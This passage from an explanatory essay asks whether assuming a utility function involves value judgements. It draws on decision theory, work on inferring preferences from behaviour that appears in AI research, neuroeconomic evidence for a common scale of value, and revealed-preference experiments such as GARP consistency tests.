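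The same person can also be described with one function that puts a weight of 0.6 on pay. It gives A 6.8 and B 5.4, and it agrees with every preference the person has. But a careers adviser who had only this function would think the person preferred A. The adviser could use it to find an acceptable job, but not every acceptable job.

Dubra and colleagues proved that a multi-utility representation exists exactly when preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. Their proof needs a technical restriction on the prizes, which holds for any finite list and for any range of sums of money with a lowest and a highest amount. The set of functions is unique in roughly the way a single utility function is. Rescaling the functions, shifting them, or adding averages of them to the set does not change the preferences they represent.

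This describes the person choosing a job more realistically, but it replaces one exact weight with two exact limits. Many people would find it just as hard to say why the range stops at 0.7 and not 0.71. The range also doesn't determine which job the person should take.

The theorem matters to the argument about value judgements because a modeller can no longer justify assuming completeness by saying that the mathematics of expected utility requires it. They may still prefer a single function because it is simpler, or because they doubt that people have many preferential gaps. Some theorists replace completeness with the weaker condition that the person could fill their gaps without breaking the other conditions. But Thoma observes that there are usually several ways to fill them, each giving different utilities, so a modeller who picks the weight of 0.6 has chosen one of them on the person's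 behalf.

### Describing outcomes finely enough

All of these theorems take the list of options as given. Someone determined to find a utility function can often do so by changing the list.

We can remove the circle from Francene's preferences by splitting Los Angeles into two options, "Los Angeles when I could have had New York" and "Los Angeles when I could have had San Francisco". She can then rank the first above New York, New York above San Francisco, and San Francisco above the second. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences.

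Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, takes this much further in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He treats whole histories of the universe as outcomes, and gives utility 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point that any history of behaviour fits a utility function that ranks that history highest. A man who spent his life walking into the same door would maximise a function that gives 1 to that life. The triviality problem is that if every possible life maximises some utility function, we learn nothing about a person from being told that they maximise one.

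The problem is slightly less severe than it looks, because the theorems are about preferences, and people have many preferences they never act on. Someone could still have circular preferences over complete histories, but redescribing the options makes these preferences very hard to observe. With the new list, completeness requires Francene to compare San Francisco with "Los Angeles when I could have had New York". Nobody could offer her that choice, because the alternative to Los Angeles would then be San Francisco, not New York. The new list therefore preserves transitivity but requires preferences that no choice could reveal, which Broome calls impractical.

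To restore some content, theorists limit which differences between outcomes may count. Shah notes that the theorem says more if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one time. But snapshots leave out things that people value, such as whether a politician won an election honestly. Other proposals let the person's concerns set the limits. Consider an employee who prefers her current job to a sideways move, the sideways move to a stressful promotion, and the promotion to her current job, because she thinks turning down a promotion just to stay put would be timid. Is "staying put after refusing a promotion" a different outcome from "staying put after refusing a sideways move"? Thoma compares three answers:

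- James Dreier separates two outcomes if in some circumstances the person actually prefers one to the other. The employee does, so her preferences are not circular.
- Philip Pettit separates them if they differ in some quality that the person cares about, where caring has to mean something more than having preferences over outcomes. We would need to find out whether she really minds being timid.
- Broome separates them only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. We would need to decide whether timidity is a reasonable thing to mind.

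Dreier's rule lets us explain away almost any circle of preferences. Under Broome's rule, transitivity does rule out some preferences, but whoever applies the rule must already have a view about what it is rational to care about. Broome argues that nobody can judge whether preferences are consistent while staying neutral about their content, because the demand for consistency rules nothing out unless there are limits on which differences matter.

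If Broome is right, whether assuming a utility function involves a judgement about how people should value things depends on who limits the descriptions of outcomes and why. A supermarket that describes outcomes only by price and product leaves out a lot because the shorter list gives good enough forecasts. Richard Bradley (2014) gives a similar practical reason in *Decision Theory*, which is that considering every feature of every outcome would take more time and effort than a decision is worth. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should consider the chance of rain and can ignore dust storms on Mars. Neither reason implies that anyone would be wrong to care about what the list omits.

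Pettit's rule also avoids Broome's conclusion, since whether the employee minds being timid is a fact about her that we could discover without approving of it. But caring has to be more than having preferences, so we can't discover this fact from her choices alone, and an economist who wants to work only with choices can't use the rule.

The value judgement becomes hard to avoid when someone uses the utility function to correct people. Suppose a model of medical choices assigns utilities only to years of life, so it treats ten years after a safe treatment and ten years after surviving a dangerous one as the same outcome. If a patient dreads gambling with their life, their answers may not fit any utility function over years, although they might fit one over years and dread. A researcher who calls those answers inconsistent and replaces them has decided that the dread should not count, and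 that decision comes from the researcher's choice of outcomes, not from the axioms.

### Being a maximiser and looking like one

Even if we agree on the list of outcomes, and a person's preferences over gambles meet all four conditions, many other descriptions fit the same preferences as well as the utility function does. So the utility function may not measure how strongly the person wants things.

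Theorems like Savage's derive a person's probabilities as well as their utilities from their preferences. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Zynda argued that the same preferences are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume that the person maximises expected utility. In one of his examples, he multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1, then adjusts the rule for combining beliefs with utilities so that every preference stays the same.

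We can similarly replace each of the tenant's utilities u with 10^u, which gives the basement 1, the bakery flat about 5 and the garden flat 10. We then evaluate a lottery by raising each outcome's number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The 70 per cent lottery comes to about 5, the same as the bakery flat, and every other preference stays the same too. But the bakery flat, which was closer to the garden flat than to the basement on the old numbers, is now closer to the basement.

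*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that some of these rival descriptions are just different notations. We could measure length on a scale where joining two planks multiplies their numbers instead of adding them, and the planks would stay the same length. On this view, Zynda's odd-looking beliefs and ordinary probabilities can represent the same state of mind. That seems right, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose someone is indifferent between an ice cream voucher valid only if tomorrow is sunny and one valid only if it rains. They might think sun and rain equally likely and enjoy ice cream equally in both. Or they might think sun half as likely as rain and enjoy ice cream twice as much in the sun. These are different states of mind, but both lead to the same indifference between the vouchers. Savage's theorem rules out the second description by assuming that an outcome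 is worth the same whatever the weather.

In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that the theorems can't establish what beliefs and desires people have, or justify the rule that people should maximise expected utility. They note that a cash machine behaves like a tireless bank teller without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires while leaving his preferences, understood as dispositions to act, unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but is still disposed to protect her. The theorems assign him the same utilities as before, which no longer describe what he wants.

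Meacham and Weisberg argue that to assume nobody's desires and preferences could differ so completely is to add a claim about psychology, which needs evidence, and they think the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the saving is the same. We can keep the theory by supposing that they get more satisfaction from the grocery bargain, but this brings back the triviality problem. Utility then becomes merely "the residue of preference once belief is factored out". If we instead define utility as whatever number the theorem produces, the definition can't be wrong, but we have no reason to think that number measures desire.

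A similar difficulty arises if we use the theorems as a guide to how people should choose. Suppose Jones wants to drink the glass of whisky in front of him more than he wants anything else available to him, but he pours it down the sink. His preferences may still meet every condition, since a puritan who maximises expected utility could have the same ones. So even if everyone ought to meet the conditions, it doesn't follow that they ought to do what best satisfies their desires.

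Defenders can fall back on the as-if reading, on which a utility function only summarises choices, and say that people should choose as if they were maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg say this "gives up the game", because it amounts to saying that people's preferences should meet the theorems' conditions, which was already a premise of the argument.

This is a little harsh, since a theorem can reveal unnoticed consequences of an assumption. A cautious tenant might accept all four conditions and also think it sensible to judge every lottery by the worst flat it could yield. The theorem shows that these views conflict. Continuity requires some lottery between the garden flat and the basement to be as good as the bakery flat, but on the tenant's rule any lottery with some chance of the basement is as bad as the basement. The theorem doesn't determine whether the tenant should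 give up the rule or continuity.

The as-if reading is enough for forecasting, but it gives little basis for correcting people. Thoma points out that if utilities are only a way of representing preferences, someone whose preferences violate the conditions has no utility function, so there is nothing they have failed to maximise. A researcher who overrules a patient's answers by appealing to the patient's "true" utilities must therefore believe that the patient has desires or reasons that those answers don't reflect. The evidence for these has to come from outside the theorem.

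## Whether behaviour or brain activity can reveal what a person values

A researcher who suspects that a patient's answers misrepresent what the patient wants could look for evidence in the patient's other behaviour or in their brain activity. Either way, the researcher has to assume something about how people's wants lead to their actions. Some AI researchers argue that these assumptions are unavoidably normative.

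### Goals and planners

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function, R, represents the person's goals by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, is the process, rational or not, that turns those goals into behaviour, so it includes the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Together, p and R explain the behaviour when p(R) = π, where π lists what the person would do in every situation.

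Consider a man who smokes every evening. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to smoke and plans well | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| He wants to quit and plans perversely | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| He wants nothing and acts by habit | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the rewards are |

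All three predict that he will smoke tonight, but they have different implications for a friend who wants to help him. The friend might buy him cigarettes if he wants to smoke, but should hide them if he wants to quit.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the smoker would do in every situation, so watching him for longer would not show which explanation is right. He might buy nicotine patches or tell his sister that he wishes he could stop, but these are more behaviour to explain. An observer who thinks he wants to smoke and plans well can add that he also wants to own patches and to complain to his sister, and one who thinks he acts by habit can add two more habits.

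Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any goals, some planner would turn those goals into that behaviour. To prove this, they choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever goals it is given. The man's evenings are therefore compatible with his wanting only money, or only world peace. Similarly, if a planner can produce the behaviour, some goals will make it do so. For a planner that always picks the highest reward, we can give a reward of 1 to whatever the man does, which is the triviality problem again.

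This uncertainty can lead someone who is trying to help to do harm. Suppose the friend must either supply cigarettes or hide them, and each outcome could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the man. If the friend hides them and the guess is as wrong as it can be, the man gets −1 when he could have had 1, a loss of 2. In that case, tossing a coin would give him 0 on average, a loss of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a helper does, there is some reward function on which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

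### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Most people would dismiss the perverse planner as contrived. When theories fit the data equally well, scientists routinely prefer the simplest, and we could try the same here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the smoker would do is a million characters long. We can turn any explanation that fits his behaviour into a program that reproduces it by adding a few characters that apply the planner to the goals. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than a million characters. But we can build all three explanations in the table by adding very little to the behaviour program. The habit explanation adds a reward of zero for everything and an instruction to ignore rewards. The explanation on which he wants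 to smoke adds a rule that rewards whatever the behaviour program does and an instruction to pick the highest reward. All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

A believable explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to specify how much the man enjoys smoking, how much he fears lung disease, and how far his cravings distort his plans. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how much detail this takes with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would need a number for each such effect, and behaviour alone doesn't determine how much of the price a person would pay for chocolate is due to bias and how much to liking chocolate.

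Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that believable explanations are longer, and they describe their main results about simplicity as "semi-formal". One difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the believable explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, have short programs. Ordinary programming languages meet this requirement, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

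Even if the believable explanation were the shortest, simplicity would not rule out its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner aim for low rewards instead of high ones, the behaviour is exactly the same, and an instruction to pick the smallest number is as short as one to pick the largest. So a preference for short programs gives us little reason to think the man enjoys smoking and fears disease rather than hates smoking and hopes for disease.

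Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar problems arise if we also count how long the program takes to run. Requiring the goals and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations in the table, but it would still allow odd mixtures, such as one in which the man acts purely from habit on weekdays, while at weekends he wants exactly what he does.

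### Are the missing assumptions value judgements?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals from behaviour requires "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

This comparison is misleading if it suggests that every such assumption is a value judgement. How bright a star looks from Earth depends on how much light it gives off and how far away it is. Any amount of light fits the observed brightness if we choose the right distance, but an astronomer who assumes a distance isn't judging how the star ought to be. What the smoker wants is also a fact about him, if he wants anything, and "people rarely pursue the opposite of their goals" is a hypothesis about psychology. The proof shows that his behaviour can't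 confirm this hypothesis by itself. Astronomers can check the distance of a nearby star by measuring how its position appears to shift as the Earth goes round the Sun. To check the hypothesis about the smoker, we would need a way to learn about his goals or his planner separately.

Some of the assumptions are harder to treat as hypotheses. Suppose two doctors know that the man enjoys each cigarette, regrets it the next morning, and would take a pill to end his cravings. One doctor counts the craving as one of the man's goals, and the other counts it as a fault in his planner. They might agree about everything he feels and would do, and disagree only on the value judgement of whether the craving should count when they decide how to help him.

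The same question arises about supposed inconsistencies. If Francene enjoyed swapping her holiday tickets in a circle, she would be paying for entertainment. We call her swaps a mistake because we doubt that anyone cares about swapping tickets for its own sake, which is an assumption about her goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that goals take the form of a reward function, so it isn't evidence for or against people having utility functions. It does support the critics' claim that modellers don't have to use a utility function to account for the data. If someone dithers for weeks between law and poetry, they may have a preferential gap, or they may have an exact preference and a planner that is slow to find it. The dithering fits both descriptions unless we make some assumption about planners.

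### Ways to supply the assumptions

One proposal is resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, a shopper who buys the same tea every week without comparing prices may be planning well, because comparing prices takes more effort than it is worth. There is some evidence that people weigh effort this way. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) describes a model by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths in which people learn from experience which mental shortcuts give good results for the effort. The model explained people's choice of strategies better than three simpler models did.

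However, we can't say that a shortcut gives good results unless we know what the person is trying to achieve. This is easy to tell when someone is solving a puzzle for money, but we don't know it about the smoker. Armstrong and Mindermann consider explaining biases as good strategies for the environment in which humans evolved. They object that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and would assume that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, an assumption contradicted by people's use of contraception.

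Another approach is to learn people's biases from data. Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that infer preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. If the smoker throws his cigarettes away every morning and buys more every evening, such a program could infer that he cares more about his health than about smoking but finds an immediate cigarette hard to resist. It can infer this because its designers gave it a short list of possible biases, which doesn't include always doing the opposite of what one wants. They also decided to treat buying the cigarettes, rather than throwing them away, as the result of bias.

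We can test some assumptions about how people plan by using tasks in which their goals are clear. Chess players nearly always want to win, so we can learn about their planning from their blunders. If a model of planning learned from one such task also predicted people's mistakes in others, we would have better reason to rely on it when their goals are unknown. But it might still fail for smoking, since craving a cigarette may affect a person's planning in ways that chess doesn't.

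We could also ask people what they count as a mistake. If a driver misses her turning while talking to a passenger, nearly everyone, including the driver, will agree that she didn't intend to. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't explain why people often agree about such cases, so people must share some assumptions about goals and rationality. But they also cite evidence that these assumptions vary. In 1984 Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other researchers found that people's accounts of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

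In later writing, Armstrong gives more weight to meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone's favourite film might depend on their mood, and they might be glad that it does. A modeller who replaced their changing preferences with one fixed favourite would be correcting something they don't want corrected. The smoker may want his preference corrected, if he would rather not want cigarettes at all. Relying on meta-preferences lets the person judge what counts as a mistake, but it takes a further judgement to say that the smoker's wish to be free of his craving should outweigh the craving.

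The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis give a deeper reason for assuming some rationality. Davidson argued that we can't treat someone as having beliefs and desires at all unless we find a good deal of sense in what they think and do. Lewis similarly held that we should interpret a person, as far as possible, as having beliefs and desires that are reasonable for someone who has lived their life. On this view, assuming that the smoker is roughly rational is part of what it means to say that he wants things, so we needn't take the perverse explanation seriously. If he smokes whenever he can, and nothing else he does or feels fits a wish to quit, then he has no such wish.

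This is a strong reply to the strangest explanations, but it gives little support to utility functions. We can make sense of a person who is torn between law and poetry, or who wouldn't accept any risk of death for ten dollars, so interpreting people doesn't require completeness or continuity. Charity also depends on what the interpreter finds reasonable. An interpreter who thinks nobody could sensibly prefer a shorter life with cigarettes to a longer one without them will tend to conclude that the man wants to quit.

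### Reading Alice's program

We might be able to learn what the smoker values from his brain, even if we can't from his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want to win money and think from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to find out which. If the code estimated her chance of winning from the cards and matched the bet when that chance was above one half, Alice would be trying to win. If it estimated the chance from Bob's behaviour and matched the bet when the chance was below one half, she would be trying to lose.

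This works only if the parts of the program do what their labels suggest. A variable named "chance of winning" might record something else. Brains have no labels, so neuroscientists have to infer what a pattern of activity represents from its causes and effects.

### Evidence for a common scale of value in the brain

Many neuroscientists think the brain gives each option a subjective value on a single scale and picks the option with the highest value. They call this scale a common currency because it would let a person compare food with money or safety. If they are right, the brain contains something quite like a utility function.

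Much of the evidence from single neurons comes from experiments in which monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. The experimenter finds the amounts at which a monkey is equally likely to choose either juice, and uses them to work out how much the monkey values one juice relative to the other. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that the activity of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, varied with these values. The activity didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so it wasn't simply preparation for a movement. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), one group of neurons in this area encodes the value of a particular juice on offer, another encodes which juice the monkey picks, and another encodes the value of that juice.

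Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also found neurons that respond to a good in the same way whatever the alternative is. Harvard University's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) illustrates this with a diner whose neurons respond equally to steak whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. If every dish has a fixed value and the diner always picks the dish with the higher value, the diner's choices will be transitive.

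Other experiments suggest that the activity reflects how much the animal wants something, not just what it is. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) reports that some orbitofrontal neurons respond to a smell that signals a particular juice, but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of it.

Most of the evidence in humans comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants in total. The studies used money, drinks, pictures and social feedback, among other things, and half of them had 17 participants or fewer. For each part of the brain, Bartra and colleagues counted how many studies reported more activity for outcomes that participants preferred, and how many reported less.

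Of the 200 studies that found more activity in some part of the brain for preferred outcomes, 72.5 per cent found it in the striatum, deep in the brain, and 56 per cent in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. Of the 77 studies that found less activity, 28.6 per cent found it in the striatum and 15.6 per cent in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These regions responded to money as well as to rewards like juice, both when people faced a decision and when they received an outcome. Levy and Glimcher's smaller meta-analysis of 2012 had found that activity for different kinds of reward overlaps in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

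Some regions seem to respond to how important an outcome is rather than how good it is. In the anterior insula, for example, some studies found more activity for better outcomes and others found more for worse ones. Bartra and colleagues suggest that such regions may respond strongly to both large gains and large losses. Their meta-analysis measures how often studies report activity in a place, not how strong that activity is. It also leaves out physical pain and psychoactive drugs, so we can learn little from it about the smoker.

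Overlap in brain activity for different rewards doesn't prove that they share a scale, since the same region could contain separate neurons for food and money. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) cites two studies with stronger evidence, in which patterns of activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicted value or preferences across different kinds of goods. But both studies used only rewards, and a better reward also attracts more attention, so the patterns could have reflected attention rather than value.

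To show that this activity affects choices, researchers have to interfere with it. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) reports that electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison between options without changing the values of the offers. But damaging or switching off the area has produced conflicting results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off the middle part in rats made no difference to their choices. Researchers have also found value signals in several other regions, so a single area may not be responsible for valuing things.

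### The case against a common scale

The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv accept that brain activity correlates with value but doubt that the brain usually computes values. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) notes that animals also pay more attention and move more vigorously for a better reward, and either change could explain activity that seems to represent value. Some orbitofrontal neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relationship with value. When an experiment has only three or four options, neurons that merely identify the options could by chance seem to rank them by value.

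Hayden and Niv also point out that many neurons' responses to an option depend on the alternatives. In an experiment published in 1999, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This looks more like the result of a comparison than a value that goes into one. Defenders reply that neurons have a maximum firing rate, so they adjust to the range on offer. If a neuron fires at its maximum for four drops of juice when four is the most available, it may fire at half that rate for four drops when eight are available. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* found that changing the range doesn't change monkeys' preferences, which suggests that later stages of the decision correct for the adjustment. This is a good answer to the evidence about ranges, but it means that we can't infer an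 option's value from a neuron's firing rate unless we know what else was on offer.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. Suppose a monkey has learned that one picture means 0.1 ml of juice and another means 0.2 ml, and it then sees two of the 0.1 ml pictures together for the first time. If its neurons represent value, they should respond to the pair much as they respond to the 0.2 ml picture. This holds even if the monkey doesn't value 0.2 ml twice as much as 0.1 ml, because the pair and the 0.2 ml picture offer the same amount of juice. They knew of nobody who had done this test.

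They also describe how a brain could choose well without calculating the value of each option. Some learning algorithms become more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the algorithm may always choose the third action, giving the four actions weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

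Some human choices look like the product of this kind of learning. In 2015 Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options was more likely to win a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When participants later had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to pick the punishing one. Someone who had learned to favour one option in each pair might do this, even though comparing the values of the two options should lead to the opposite choice.

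People also use shortcuts in which they compare options on one feature at a time. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) describes a rule in which people choose by the feature that differs most between the options. A tenant using this rule would choose between two flats by rent if their rents differed a lot and their locations were similar. The tenant never combines rent and location into one value, but the rule can predict much the same choices as models in which people do. Brain activity could therefore correlate with the values in a utility model even if the tenant never calculated them.

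Sripada replies that these critics look for value in too few places. The algorithm that learned to choose the third action didn't store a value for each option, but during learning, a single measure of reward determined which actions it strengthened. Similarly, someone who chooses a flat by rent alone may have learned that this shortcut usually gives good results for little effort. A person can use what Sripada calls a common currency while learning, or when choosing between strategies, even if they don't use it to compare the options directly.

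This is a plausible account of how people come to make good choices, but it suggests that a person's values are harder to read from their brain than some had hoped. Nicotine may have trained the smoker's habit years ago through a reward signal that plays no part in his decision tonight. Finding that signal would help explain why he smokes without showing how much he now values smoking. Sripada also accepts that the common-currency view may have important exceptions, and that evidence could refute it in particular areas. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026), a systematic review, lists as unresolved whether choices always require an integrated subjective value.

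### What a value signal would prove

Suppose neuroscientists found neurons in the smoker's brain that passed Hayden and Niv's test, fired more for a cigarette than for an evening without one, and changed his choices when stimulated. This would be strong evidence against the explanation that he wants nothing and smokes whatever the rewards are. Other facts about the neurons could also count against the perverse explanation. For example, if they fired less after he had smoked several cigarettes, it would be more natural to think that they represent wanting than dread. Such evidence could supply some of the information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed is missing from behaviour.

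But brain activity can reveal only so much about values beyond what choices show. Hayden and Niv imagine neurons whose firing perfectly matches value as measured from an animal's choices. To show that these neurons represent value and not just preference, we would need a case where the two differ, and a way to know the animal's values in that case without relying on its choices. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". We could ask a person what they value, but if their answer conflicted with their choices, we would have to decide which to believe.

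The smoker's words and choices may well conflict. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting something from liking it, and a brain signal that drives his choices might reflect a craving he would gladly lose. From that signal we could learn about his present motives, and perhaps some of his present values, but not what he would value after more reflection.

Finding a value in the brain for each option would not show that a person's preferences meet the conditions for a utility function either. Sripada distinguishes the values that neuroscientists look for, which cause choices, from the utilities of economic theory, which represent consistent preferences. The values in the brain could change with mood or with the other options available, and could lead someone to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Someone torn between law and poetry might also choose whichever career produced more brain activity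 that morning, without having a settled judgement that it was better.

If the brain turned out to have no common scale, the as-if reading would be unaffected. But a researcher who overrules a patient's answers could no longer say that the patient's brain had already computed the right numbers and the answers didn't reflect them.

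## Experiments on whether choices are consistent

On the as-if reading, a utility function only has to fit a person's choices, so we can test it without knowing what the person is thinking. Economists do this by recording a series of choices and checking whether any utility function fits them all.

### A test for any utility function

Suppose a shopper spends $10 on fruit on Monday and another $10 on Tuesday, after the prices have changed:

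| Day | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | What she buys | What the other day's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $0.50 | $1.00 | 4 apples, 8 oranges | $5 |
| Tuesday | $1.00 | $0.50 | 10 apples | $8 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket of ten apples and still had $5 for more fruit. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and had $2 left, so by the same reasoning she must prefer Tuesday's. No utility function can represent both preferences, because it would have to give each basket a higher number than the other.

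Contradictions can also involve a chain of choices. If she buys A when she could afford B, and B when she could afford C, she indirectly reveals that she finds A at least as good as C. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that she never buys C when A would have cost less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices from budgets like these satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function fits it and gives higher numbers to larger baskets. Without the assumption that more is better, a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any purchases, which is the triviality problem again.

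Few people pass the test perfectly over many choices, so economists usually report how close someone comes. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how far we must shrink every budget, by the same proportion, before the person's choices stop contradicting each other. If we shrink the shopper's budgets to just under $8, she can't afford Monday's basket on Tuesday and the contradiction disappears, so her index is 0.8. Someone who never violates GARP scores 1.

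Economists often say that someone who scores 0.8 wastes 20 per cent of their income. In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, from which the shopper's figures are adapted, Echenique (2021) objects that waste only makes sense relative to some goal. The shopper's goal can't be utility, since no utility function fits her choices. If her goal was to get the same two baskets, she could have saved 35 per cent by buying each on the other day, for $13 in total. Echenique also gives an example in which Alice shops by one set of preferences in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches between two sets every period. Both score 0.8, because the index depends on how severe the conflicts are and little on how often they happen.

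### How close people come

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave this test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue and a red account, at an exchange rate that changed between rounds. The computer then picked one account at random, with equal chances, and only the points in that account could earn money.

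Choi and colleagues found that 22.8 per cent of participants never violated GARP, which means that a utility function fitted their choices exactly. The economist Hal Varian had suggested a threshold of 0.95, and 45.2 per cent of participants scored above it. The average score was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated participants who chose at random, all of whom violated GARP. Most people were therefore much more consistent than they would have been if they had chosen at random.

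However, some strange choices also pass. Someone who always puts every point in the blue account scores 1, because a function that counts only blue points fits their choices. When blue is the more expensive account, this person gets fewer points for the same chance of being paid. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues combined each participant's data with a mirror image in which the accounts were swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733.

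Choi and colleagues use the score to measure the quality of people's decisions. They argue that if no utility function fits a person's choices, then "those choices cannot be considered purposeful". Here they treat a mismatch with the model as a fault in the person, which is what the critics object to. They do offer some evidence that consistency is useful. Among people in charge of their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after allowing for differences in income and education. This suggests that the test measures something that helps people build savings, but it doesn't show that inconsistent choices have no purpose. A participant who wants both a safe payment and a chance of a large one has two purposes, and might favour each in different rounds.

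Some apparent inconsistency may also come from making people pick only one option. A person who is indifferent between a book token and a coffee voucher might take the token today and the voucher tomorrow. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, therefore let 138 participants select as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. Only five people's selections fitted a utility function perfectly. On average, Gerasimou had to discard about 11 of a participant's 50 selections to make the rest fit. Discarding 15 or fewer was enough for 72 per cent of participants, whereas the most consistent of 10,000 simulated random choosers needed 25 discarded. Of the participants in this 72 per cent, 83 per cent were indifferent between at least two options.

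Gerasimou counts selecting two options together as indifference, but someone with a preferential gap might also select both. The small-improvement test could distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

People also become more consistent with practice. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) had 308 people in Britain and Germany choose from the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback and with the option of declining to choose. By the last round, the choices of 57.5 per cent fitted an ordinal utility function and those of 40 per cent fitted expected utility, nearly twice as many as in the first round. Over all 75 decisions, the shares were only about a quarter and a fifth. The participants may have been discovering preferences they already had, in which case their later choices are a better guide to what they value. Or they may have settled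 on a convenient rule for getting through the experiment, which would produce much the same choices.

### Trading civilians against soldiers

Points and gift cards are far from what most people mean by values. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) applied the same test to a moral dilemma. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die. If it bombs cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose to kill fewer civilians, and every four it kills will save about six soldiers.

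Guzmán and colleagues asked 1,745 American adults which solution felt morally right in 21 versions of the dilemma. The versions varied in the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed. This ratio works like the relative price of apples and oranges, so the same reasoning applies. When neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war, 71 per cent of participants never violated GARP. Simulated participants who answered at random typically violated it 61 times.

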